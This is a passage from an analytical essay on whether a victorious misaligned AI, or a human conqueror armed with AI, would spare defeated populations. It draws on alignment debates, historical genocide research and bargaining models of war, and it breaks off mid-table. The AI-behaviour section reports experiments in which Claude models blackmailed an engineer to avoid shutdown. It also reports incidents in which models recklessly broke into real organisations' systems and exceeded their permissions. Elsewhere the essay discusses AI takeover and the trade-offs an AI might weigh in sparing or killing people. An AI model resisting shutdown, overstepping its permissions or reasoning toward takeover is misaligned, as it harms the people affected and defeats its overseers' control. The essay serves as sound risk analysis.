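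The most serious objection is that an AI could care slightly about people yet be unwilling to devote even a small share of its resources to them. Whether it would be willing depends on how it values resources.

Suppose a victorious AI values each additional star as much as the last. It will wait a month to spare people only if human survival is worth more to it than 15 billion stars, even though those stars are a tiny part of what it will have. If instead each extra star matters less as the AI gets richer, so that every doubling of its resources is worth the same, it will wait if human survival is worth more than about two parts in 100 billion of the value of a doubling. So two AI systems could both prefer, other things being equal, that people live, but only one of them would spare anybody.

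A commenter on Redwood Research's post imagined an AI that loses 1 point for each human death and gains 1,000 for each star it can use, and supposed that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing people. The AI would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, which is the value of 8 million stars. But on the round figures above, it would lose nearly 200 billion stars for each year of delay, so it would wait less than half an hour.

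Greenblatt answers that by a slight concern he means one that would lead an AI to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for people, even after learning how vast those resources are. He thinks such preferences are fairly natural, because many motives don't involve adding up the value of all the matter in the universe. Very few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a spare galaxy, however useful the galaxy was. If an AI's concern worked like a rule against killing, or like a small fixed budget, the number of stars it could gain would not affect whether it spared people.

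This answer works, but only for an AI whose concern for people would persist even when the stakes are enormous. Sparing people would take few resources, but that alone cannot show that an AI would have such concern. Christiano says that a tiny preference for or against sparing people would outweigh the resources at stake, and an AI might slightly prefer that people were gone, or that the Earth in particular were a giant data centre.

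Greenblatt gives other cases in which an AI's slight concern for people would not save them. One is an impatient AI, which would lose much more than one part in a million of what it values if it were delayed by a month. Even slight impatience is enough. An agent that values everything 1 percent less for each year it has to wait would lose about one part in 1,200 by waiting a month, some 50 million times the loss calculated from the shrinking of the reachable universe. Economists routinely assume that people are more impatient than this. Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also gain less from taking over and be more willing to make deals with people, so it might never fight the war. Still, the argument that an AI would give up very little by sparing people assumes an AI more patient than any human institution has ever been.

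An AI might also want to spare people but never get round to it. Human organisations are very bad at carrying out minor aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims would take little effort. A company might sincerely prefer not to disturb the birds nesting on a building site and still flatten it on schedule. Greenblatt thinks AI systems running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this than people are. Christiano and Greenblatt both make an exception for a race or war between AI systems, in which a short delay could lose one side far more than a billionth of its resources.

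### Trade with other powerful beings, and fear of them

An AI that did not care about people might still keep some alive because someone else cared about them. Shulman objected that Soares had left out the value humans might have for trade and science, and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond if it killed them. If the AI expanded through space for billions of years, it might meet alien civilizations. Some of them might trade for living humans out of sympathy or curiosity, or might distrust an AI that had exterminated its makers.

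Greenblatt also counts on what philosophers call acausal trade, which is trade between parties who can never have any contact. Each party predicts what the other would want and do, then does its share of the bargain. For example, people somewhere in a very large universe may have built advanced AI and kept control of it. They could set aside some of their resources for things that victorious AI systems elsewhere would value, on the understanding that those systems spared the humans they had defeated. An AI good enough at predicting such people might decide that the trade was worth sparing its humans for.

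Christiano describes a version of this view in which the AI spares people out of caution. A powerful civilization could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have beaten humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really won would struggle to rule out being in such a simulation. If it put the chance at one in a billion, and expected the reward for kindness to be worth 2 percent of everything it could otherwise gain, sparing people would be worth 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of that total. It would lose 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ by delaying for a month to spare them, so it should accept the delay.

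The calculation shows how little is needed, but the reasoning is hard to trust. A different simulator might reward speed or want the Earth turned into something else, and nobody can tell whether one chance in a billion is too high or too low for any of them. The bargain between distant parties is also weaker if advanced AI is very hard to control, because few humans anywhere will have succeeded and they will have little to offer. Greenblatt replies that even a tiny fraction of those with power would be enough if they devoted a fair amount of their resources to it. He concedes that the AI would also have to care about at least some of these considerations, which isn't obvious.

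Soares finds some of this plausible. He accepts that an AI might record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, though the idea that distant agents should cooperate merely because they reason alike has struck him as "mumbojumbo". Brain records are still a problem for Greenblatt's argument, because a buyer interested in humans might be satisfied with a recording. A recording also gives the seller more options, since it can be copied, stored for a billion years and revived in whatever setting a customer prefers. The commenter who imagined the AI with points for deaths and stars also argued that the aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for it.

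*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) proposes a simpler motive for caution. A superintelligence may expect something more powerful to succeed it, and may treat weaker beings well in the hope that its successor will do the same. Van Belle calls this "recurprocity" and has high confidence in it, but acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for any of the paper's principles. One clear weakness is that the successor would need some reason to care how its predecessor had behaved. Human conquerors have also usually had stronger rivals to worry about, yet many were cruel to the weak.

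### People as maintenance workers

A more practical reason to leave people alive applies during the war and soon after a victory. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's economy would destroy itself too. It runs on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years and come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, in which each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Engineers pass it on by working together, and rival firms have struggled to copy it.

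Even a superintelligence could not be sure it could do all this until it had tried, and AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term plans would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Good robots would not immediately solve the problem either, since most people have capable hands and still can't make a chip. If the AI tested itself by running its own power grid and chip factories, people would be much more likely to notice than if it only concealed its aims. It could instead persuade or force the right people to keep working, but there are many of them, spread across the world.

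One reader reasonably objected that the argument never seriously considers the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways to make it easier. An AI that planned ahead could stockpile chips, run its older ones more gently, or make do with simpler chips that are easier to manufacture. It would also have years to learn, because only some of its hardware would fail each year. If companies were already automating their factories and power stations for profit, they would be doing the AI's testing for it, and it might not have to practice in secret.

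People who expect AI to be peaceful sometimes compare humans to bees, which we could wipe out but protect because they pollinate crops. That protection would last only until someone found a cheaper way to pollinate crops, and the horses in Soares's example were once just as useful as bees. An AI that could do most industrial work at least as well as people would need people only until it had built enough robots, and an industrial expansion would consist of building them.

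An AI that still depended on people would therefore be unlikely to exterminate them early, which would give a defeated humanity some time. Most individuals would get little protection from this, because an AI that needed engineers, miners and the farmers who fed them would have no use for billions of others. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might also kill fewer people to keep its human allies during the transition, but this protection would be short-lived too. In both cases, humanity's long-run survival would depend on whether the AI had come to want people alive for some other reason by the time it no longer needed them.

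### What the survivors might be left with

An AI could keep people alive without leaving them the Earth. Greenblatt expects that an AI that cared only a tiny amount about people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping humans in shelters. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then resume expanding.

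Feeding people in the shelters would take about 10 kilowatts each if 1 percent of the electricity used by the lamps ended up as food. For everyone alive today, that comes to 8 × 10¹³ watts, four times the energy humanity now uses but only about a five-trillionth of the Sun's output. The AI would lose far more from the early pause than from running the shelters.

Scanning people's brains and keeping them as digital copies would take even fewer resources. Greenblatt estimates perhaps a trillionth of resources, which corresponds to about two days' delay. He would count people who agreed to this as alive, but if only digital copies remained, every human would still have died. Keeping a few thousand people alive in a shelter would avoid that and take only slightly more resources, so an AI willing to keep copies would usually have enough to do this too. The greater danger is that it would see no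 point in keeping people's bodies alive.

Shulman thinks that even a very small share of resources could give people something much better than a shelter. They need not be confined to the Solar System or to primitive technology, since allowing either freedom would take few of the victor's resources. Shulman is right about the resources, but each extra freedom requires the AI to have a more specific kind of concern for people, and an AI that simply wanted humans to exist could keep them in a zoo. Even the better outcomes on this list are cases of disempowerment, because people would keep what they had only for as long as the AI allowed it.

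### What today's AI systems suggest about concern for people

Much of this disagreement depends on whether training gives an AI a concern for people that persists in situations it was never trained for. Experiments on current systems provide a little evidence about this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in fictional dilemmas where the AI could reach a goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

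The researchers first trained a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers then had the model practise giving thoughtful advice to users who faced dilemmas, without ever having to resist temptation itself. This worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth as much training text as the largest set of practice dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and stories about AI systems behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

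This gives Christiano's view some support, because text about good character changed how the models acted in very different circumstances, and the improvement survived later rounds of training. But one of the older models behaved noticeably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct depended partly on a character it had learned to play, and a system that had changed itself many times might no longer play that character. Training directly on the dilemmas also produced models that did well on the dilemmas and badly elsewhere, so a developer could easily believe that an AI cared about people when it had only learned to pass a test.

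Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They had two models read different documents about the values they were meant to have, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. Good behaviour in training is therefore compatible with more than one set of motives, and Soares's worry about altered copies is about which set an AI would end up with.

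Anthropic's own researchers do not sound confident about alignment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), whose team studies the inner workings of the models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that a recent model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This will make it harder to find out what motives a model has. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from an essay for Anthropic's staff, takes a more favourable view. The author considers most current models pretty well aligned and would probably prefer the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, to those of an average human, but is still very worried about later systems.

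Some of the most relevant evidence comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. A search of roughly 481 million records found no other case as bad. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model went beyond what it was allowed to do in nine of 43 runs,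 affecting real people and organisations. In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that the released versions have.

These models showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the four break-ins to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. That resembles Greenblatt's case of an AI whose concern for people never influences what it does. The break-ins are also slight evidence against Christiano's argument from caution. He expects an AI that suspects it is in a simulation to behave kindly in case someone is watching, but these models thought they were in a simulation and became careless with real systems. However, nobody had offered them a reward for kindness, and they were not nearly capable enough to reason about who might be simulating them.

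These results are very little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. An experiment that measures bad behaviour to the nearest percent cannot detect whether a system would give up one part in 66 billion of its resources to keep people alive. A misaligned AI that fought humanity and won would also be one whose training had failed badly, so it would probably care less about people than a typical model does. Christiano's argument requires so little concern for people that even failed training might leave enough of it, but no experiment so far has tested a system in a position anything like that of a victorious AI.

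## What human victors armed with AI would do with the defeated

A state or faction that won a war with the help of AI would want at least its own people to live. The losers would be at risk. Conquerors have wiped out whole peoples, but far more often they have ruled them, usually for reasons other than kindness.

Around 1230, when the Mongols were conquering northern China, some nobles at the court of Ögedei Khan proposed getting rid of the inhabitants and turning their fields into pasture. According to the official history of the Yuan dynasty, Ögedei's adviser Yelü Chucai answered that the inhabitants could pay 500,000 ounces of silver a year in taxes, as well as silk and grain. Ögedei let him try, the taxes came in, and the land remained farmland.

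Conquerors had other reasons to let the defeated live. People who expect a massacre will fight to the end, so mercy can shorten a war. A conqueror also needs local officials and some acceptance of its rule, has to worry about revenge, and can rarely spare enough soldiers to hunt down a scattered population.

None of this required a belief that civilians should be safe. *Fireside Friday, December 8, 2023* (2023), a post on the history blog ACOUP, describes that norm as relatively new. For most of history, people broadly assumed that enemy civilians were fair targets for mass violence or enslavement. In the oldest kind of warfare, civilians were often the main target, because the attackers wanted to drive their neighbours off the land rather than tax them.

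### Research on mass killing in war

*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) analysed 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000 to look for the causes of mass killing. Valentino uses the term for cases in which 50,000 or more noncombatants die in deliberate killings over no more than five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, and much more likely in guerrilla wars where the rebels had strong local support or seriously threatened the government.

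The title comes from Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish that swim in the sea of the people. Soldiers struggle to find guerrillas, but the villagers who feed them are "virtually defenseless and impossible to conceal", as Valentino puts it in a passage reprinted in Political Violence at Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012). Some governments have therefore found it easier to attack the villagers than the fighters.

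According to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), Alexander Downes's data set covers 100 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and counts a government as targeting civilians if it bombarded cities indiscriminately, starved people through blockades or sieges, massacred them or forced them to move. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), Downes tested several explanations against each other statistically and found support for two. Governments target civilians when they are desperate to win a long and costly war, or when they want to annex land and see its inhabitants as a threat. His book *Targeting Civilians in War* reaches the same conclusion and adds detailed case studies.

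The fate of a defeated population depends heavily on why the victor kills civilians. A desperate government that attacks civilians to make the enemy give up has no reason to continue after a surrender, but a government that wants the land may do most of its killing after it has won.

In *Victims of War*, the historian Hew Strachan (2008) says Downes's explanation is too simple. He objects that Downes blames Germany's food shortage in the First World War entirely on the British blockade, though the Germans also moved farm workers into war industries and distributed food badly. He also thinks the type of government mattered more than Downes allows. His objections would change the explanation of particular cases, but they hardly affect the difference between coercing an enemy and clearing land.

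Wars of colonial conquest have been much worse for civilians. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) uses roughly 600 sources in six languages to compile 193 cases of a state taking part in a colonial war between 1816 and 2003, and compares them with existing data on wars between states.

| | Wars between states | Colonial wars |
|---|---|---|
| States that targeted civilians | 31 percent | 76 percent |
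| States that carried out mass killing | 6 percent | 12 percent |

Downes had found, based on 84 cases, that 29 percent of colonial powers targeted civilians. MacDonald suspects the difference comes from his larger sample and from newer historical work, which has uncovered abuses in campaigns that scholars used to consider restrained. He also counts eight mass killings in colonial wars after 1945, while Valentino and colleagues counted two. Older figures for violence against civilians in colonial wars are probably too low.

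MacDonald then estimated how much different conditions raised the chance that a colonial power would target civilians. A large settler population raised it by 61 percentage points. Settlers often wanted the land for themselves, and the colonial government depended on them too much to restrain them. A perceived racial difference added 46 points, though this effect was statistically significant in only four of his five models. Ruling through local chiefs and militias added 34 points, and guerrilla resistance added 18.

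Even in colonial wars, about seven in eight states stayed below the threshold for mass killing, set at 50,000 deaths. This is only weak evidence that they spared the people they fought, because a fixed threshold doesn't count the destruction of small peoples. The Nama of southern Africa, for example, numbered about 20,000 before their war with Germany, so a victor could have killed all of them without reaching the threshold.

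### Four defeated populations

Germany and Japan surrendered unconditionally in 1945, and the victors could have done almost anything to them. Two smaller peoples, the Dzungars of Central Asia and the Herero of southern Africa, were nearly destroyed after their defeats.

| Population | Approximate number before defeat | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germans, 1945 | 65 million | Occupation, then two new German states |
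| Japanese, 1945 | 72 million | Occupation until 1952, then independence |
| Dzungars, 1755–1758 | 600,000 | Most died or fled, and many survivors became slaves |
| Herero, 1904–1908 | 60,000 to 80,000 | About 15,000 remained in 1911 |

The United States spared the defeated Japanese despite American hatred of them. In a Gallup poll of December 1944, 13 percent of Americans wanted to kill all the Japanese after the war, and American bombers killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the months that followed. The bombing stopped when Japan surrendered. The occupiers then found it easier to rule through the existing government than to replace it. General Douglas MacArthur warned in January 1946 that putting the emperor on trial might force him to ask for a million troops. The United States had no plans to settle Japan or Germany, and it soon wanted both as allies against the Soviet Union.

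Germany's eastern neighbours did want land. Poland and the Soviet Union annexed the east of the country, and about 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from there and elsewhere in eastern Europe. Hundreds of thousands of them died. The same defeat therefore had very different results for Germans depending on whether the victor wanted their land, as Downes's theory would predict.

The Dzungars were a Mongol people who lived in what is now northern Xinjiang. China's Qing dynasty conquered them in 1755 with the help of a Dzungar noble, Amursana, and the Qianlong Emperor at first intended to rule them through four khans. After Amursana rebelled, the emperor ordered his troops to kill the able-bodied men and hand over the women and children as slaves, and he reprimanded commanders who were too lenient. The nineteenth-century historian Wei Yuan estimated that smallpox killed 40 percent of the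 Dzungars and the army killed 30 percent, while 20 percent fled. The dynasty then filled the land with settlers and garrisons.

The Herero rose against German rule in January 1904. General Lothar von Trotha drove them into a desert, sealed off the waterholes, and in October ordered his men to shoot any Herero man found inside the colony, armed or not. MacDonald quotes German commanders there as saying one could not wage war "humanely" against "nonhumans". But the colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, had argued against destroying the Herero because the colony needed them as herders and labourers. In Berlin, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told the Kaiser that von Trotha's policy was un-Christian, impractical, bad for the colony's economy and damaging to Germany's reputation. The Kaiser cancelled the order in December, when most of the Herero were already dead. The army put survivors into forced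 labour camps, where nearly half the prisoners died.

The clearest differences between these cases are that the Qing and the German colonists wanted the land and had just faced a rebellion, while Japan and Germany in 1945 had governments or armies that could surrender for everyone. The victors of 1945 also had more to gain from living allies than from empty territory. Racial contempt and the victor's power don't distinguish the cases well, because many Americans felt racial contempt for the Japanese and the United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons. Four cases prove little alone, but these fit the patterns in the larger data sets.

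### What AI would change for a conqueror

Advanced AI would weaken two of Bülow's objections to extermination by making it more practical for the victor and reducing the economic loss from it. It would have much less effect on his moral objection.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them. This argument applies equally well to a conquered country.

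The victors would probably still need human labour for a while. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. A person who works ten hours a day for $3, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, costs 30 cents an hour. A ruthless victor might therefore find forced labour cheaper than robots for some time, although workers also need guards and robots can work through the night. During this period the defeated would be more likely to face slavery than extermination. Later their labour would have no economic value, and the victor would have less reason to enslave them or keep them alive.

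In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, because it doesn't depend on their work and taxes. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their income from AI to lose their reasons to invest in people in the same way. The comparison is better evidence for neglect than for killing. Several oil-rich monarchies pay their citizens generously to keep them quiet, and Norway's democracy survived its oil boom. But a defeated enemy would have less claim on the victor than the victor's own citizens do, and neglect can kill people who have lost their farms and jobs.

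A conqueror also needs soldiers who obey. Davidson and colleagues say that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and note that soldiers often refuse to help with coups. They imagine a military that rushes to deploy robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. Some robots might then obey an illegal order.

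Governments that set out to massacre foreigners or minorities have generally found enough people willing to do it. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men let them choose whether to take part in shooting the Jews of a Polish town. According to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), only about a dozen refused at first, though more dropped out once the shooting had begun. AI would make less difference to a government like that than to a ruler whose army would refuse to carry out a massacre.

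AI forces would also be easier to control, which could protect some people. MacDonald found that colonial powers were less likely to target civilians where they governed through their own officials, because they could restrain their own forces better than they could restrain settlers or local militias. A victor that wanted to prevent massacres could presumably do so more reliably with machines than with angry soldiers. If developers trained military AI to refuse unlawful orders, it might refuse more consistently than soldiers do.

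The defeated would also find it much harder to hide. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough computing power to run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. The low end is one AI for every 8,000 people alive, and the high end is more than one per person. A victor with cameras, drones and that many AIs analyzing the footage around the clock could track almost everyone in a conquered country.

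This makes genocide easier to carry out, but it weakens one of the main motives for mass killing. Governments have attacked villages because they couldn't find the guerrillas. A victor that could pick out the few thousand people fighting it would have much less reason to kill the millions who weren't.

Scholars disagree about when mass killing crushes a rebellion. Pischeda (2010) mentions a view that it works mainly when the government is far stronger than the rebels. An AI-armed victor would have that advantage, but the results in *Draining the Sea* suggest that it would feel less need for mass killing, because governments turn to it most often when rebels seriously threaten them. A narrow victory may be the most dangerous outcome, because the winner could kill on a huge scale and would still fear the losers' recovery.

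### Restraints that would remain

Most people don't want to take part in genocide or live under a government that commits it, and AI would not change this. The effect of this aversion on policy is harder to establish. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants in wars between 1900 and 2003. Strachan suggests that democracies have targeted civilians partly because they believe that people can overthrow their rulers, so they expected hunger or bombing to turn the enemy's population against its government. Voters therefore can't be relied on to object to the killing of civilians during a war, but the democracies that bombed Germany and Japan also fed their people afterwards.

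Laws against killing civilians appear to be weak without pressure from other countries. In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Valentino, Huth and Croco found no evidence that signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions reduced the deliberate killing of civilians in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. In *Third Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* (2019), Appel and Prorok studied the same period and found fewer civilian deaths when most of a state's allies and trading partners had ratified treaties against targeting civilians. They argue that governments expect these partners to punish them. Jessica Stanton finds that in civil wars, too, governments and rebels often hold back from attacking civilians if they need support at home or abroad.

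A victor that still had rivals would have to consider these reactions and the possibility of retaliation, including nuclear retaliation. A complete victory would remove most of this pressure. Davidson and colleagues suggest that whoever seized power in the leading AI country could eventually control the rest of the world, replace even their closest allies with machines, and rule indefinitely. They warn that this concentration of power could lead to atrocities.

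Indefinite rule is dangerous even if the ruler starts out harmless. Suppose the chance that a regime decides to exterminate some group is only 1 percent in each decade. Over 500 years, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40 percent

The chance that the victors would kill the defeated would change over time, because their regime might become gentler as it grew more secure, or crueller under a later ruler. But nobody outside the regime could stop it if it decided to kill them.

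A victor made rich by AI could afford to keep the defeated alive. Supporting 100 million people at $1,000 a year each would cost $100 billion, less than a tenth of 1 percent of current world output. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same share would support everyone alive. Rich countries already give about 0.3 percent of their national income in foreign aid, mostly to people who have no power over them. A victor would need only a little of this generosity, provided it didn't see the losers as a threat. It might still want their land, which AI can't multiply, but a victor that rich could afford to house them elsewhere. Forced removal on that scale would be a terrible crime and would probably kill many people, but the victor would have little reason to kill the rest.

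### Genocide and extinction as war aims

The 1948 United Nations Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The group is always only part of humanity, and the killers normally expect to outlive it. A human conqueror could therefore want genocide and still have every reason to avoid human extinction, which would kill the victors too.

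Even a ruling group that killed everyone else would not make humanity extinct, because its own members could still have children. A very small group, such as one dictator's household, might later die out because it had too few people, but it is unlikely to have intended this.

A human victor could cause extinction by accident if it used a weapon that escaped its control, such as a disease that spread to its own population. Deliberate extinction would require people who wanted everyone dead, including themselves. Critch and Tsimerman suggest that some people might want to punish humanity for past genocides or environmental damage, end human suffering, or make way for AI that lacks humanity's flaws. Others might see killing everyone as the ultimate proof of their power.

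Critch and Tsimerman mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as a group that has openly called for extinction, but it asks people to stop having children and doesn't advocate killing them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected an apocalyptic war, but its members hoped to survive it. People who want no survivors seem to be very rare, and none has come close to controlling an army.

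AI might help people who want to kill everyone more than it would help an ordinary conqueror. A conqueror can promise soldiers land, money or safety, but hardly anyone will fight for a cause that would kill their own children. A few people with a loyal machine army would not need to persuade anyone to fight. They would still have to obtain that army and defeat everyone who wanted to live, including governments with AI of their own.

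A victor could also lose control of its AI. Davidson and colleagues note that if coup leaders unknowingly relied on misaligned AI, the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a version of the argument posted on the forum LessWrong, thinks a human power grab would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the power grab and could not easily use other people to control it.

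This seems right, especially for a ruler who wants absolute loyalty. Such a ruler might have each generation of AI build the next, with no one else checking the results, and would have disarmed or killed many of the people who could have resisted if something went wrong. If it did, the AI would decide what happened to the winners as well as the losers, so the ruler's wish to survive would protect nobody.

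## Why a war could become total without anyone wanting extermination

A war can kill far more people than either side intended at the start. Goldstein's account of how this could happen with AI starts from the older puzzle of why wars happen. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing to divide it peacefully.

### The bargaining model

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version of the puzzle in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to a risky and costly fight.

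Suppose A and B are in dispute over resources worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, the winner would take everything, and the fighting would destroy a share *d*. With even odds and 20 percent destroyed, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. Any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than fighting. In general, A's share can lie anywhere from

p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

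The upper limit should be the most that B would let A have, but Goldstein prints it as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what B expects to get from war.

The distance between the two limits is always *d*, so the more a war would destroy, the more room there is for a deal. By this reasoning, a war that both sides expected to be ruinous should be the easiest to avoid. If a war would ruin humanity but hardly hurt the AI side, there would still be room for a deal, but the AI side could demand much more.

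### Disagreement about who would win

A deal becomes impossible if the two sides are too optimistic about winning. If war would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over, they can still agree as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 125 percent. For example, if each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each wants at least 48 percent of the original total, because that is 60 percent of the 80 percent that would survive a war. If each thinks its chance is 65 percent, each wants at least 52 percent, and the two demands add up to more than the whole.

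Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement to be common between humans and AI. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and some human weapons, such as diseases, might not affect machines. Both sides would also have reason to bluff. He also expects some leaders to assume that AI will always be an obedient tool, and so put their chances of winning at 100 percent. They would insist on 0.8, while an AI that thought the odds were even would want 0.4.

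Some of these reasons can also support the opposite conclusion. Goldstein concedes that both sides might find a war equally hard to predict, though he thinks humans and AI would analyse the evidence differently. Fearon makes a related point about wars between states in a later essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If AI makes it easier to break into military computers, commanders will trust their own systems less, which could make them more reluctant to attack.

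The model also limits which wars overconfidence can cause. If a war would destroy half of everything, neither side can expect to end up with more than the remaining half, even if it is certain to win, so a deal is always possible. Disagreement about who would win therefore tends to start wars that both sides expect to do fairly little damage, though they could be wrong about that too.

### Preventive war and the race to superintelligence

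A deal can also fail because one side can't trust the other to keep it. Powell (2006) argues that such commitment problems, which usually arise from a shift in power, may explain wars that disagreement about the odds cannot.

Suppose A and B are evenly matched this year, but from next year B will have a 90 percent chance of winning any war. The disputed resources yield 1 unit a year for five years, and a war at any time destroys 20 percent of what remains. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year, or 2 in total. If A waits, B can later limit A's share to what A could expect from fighting then, which is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a year. Even if B gives A everything in the first year, A gets only 1 + 4 × 0.08 = 1.32 in total.

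So A attacks, although an even split for all five years would have given each side 2.5. B could promise such a split, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

Goldstein thinks AI would cause shifts like this because its abilities grow with more computing power, sometimes jump suddenly, and could grow faster once AI systems improve themselves. He cites work by Fearon suggesting that gradual shifts are less dangerous, since the two sides can keep adjusting the terms. Some obvious compromises with an AI would also be unstable because they would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be much weaker afterwards, and people who let an AI improve itself would soon face a stronger one.

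States racing to build superintelligence could have the same problem with each other. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "trampling" to mean using powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, and consider how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not do this. They find two main difficulties. Penalties that look large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger, and a government that means well now might change its mind, or lose office, before it has that power. They think any promise would be hard to make credible if the United States were certain to gain such an advantage.

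Rivals are unlikely to be certain, however. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that it would use it to destroy them. Suppose a rival government thinks attacking American AI projects would certainly stop them but carries a 10 percent risk of its own country's destruction. If it puts the three chances at 50, 60 and 40 percent, its risk of being trampled is

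0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12 percent

and attacking looks safer. If the Americans can bring the last figure down from 40 to 30 percent, the risk falls to 9 percent and waiting looks safer. These figures are invented, but they show why Patell and Guest think partial reassurance could be enough. One of their suggestions is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour.

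Researchers differ widely on how likely a preventive attack is. Burdette and Demelash analysed the conditions that would tempt a state to attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A later version for the RAND Corporation, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop someone else from getting one. Fearon thinks neither kind of attack would make much sense between nuclear powers, because advanced AI would not let a state safely invade a country that could still destroy its cities.

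But leaders act on what they believe. In the same volume as Fearon's essay, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that the mere fear of a decisive advantage could provoke an attack. The RAND study found the danger greatest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, points out that this creates a dilemma for government advisers, since explaining how powerful AI might become could make war more likely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American progress closely, but notes that many influential people there doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, which would make a preventive attack less tempting.

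An attack of this kind need not start a total war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) reviews this policy. The sabotage could be a cyberattack that kills nobody. But a government that attacks because it believes its survival is at stake has little reason to stop if the first attempt fails, and its victim may not know how far the attack will go.

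### Why the usual limits might be missing

Most wars have limits. In the Korean War, for example, China and the United States fought each other in Korea but did not invade each other's territory. Goldstein's third cause of disaster is that humans and AI might be unable to agree on any such limits, even if both wanted them. He illustrates this with a simple game, where each number is what one side gets, depending on what both sides do.

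| | Enemy keeps the war limited | Enemy wages total war |
|---|---|---|
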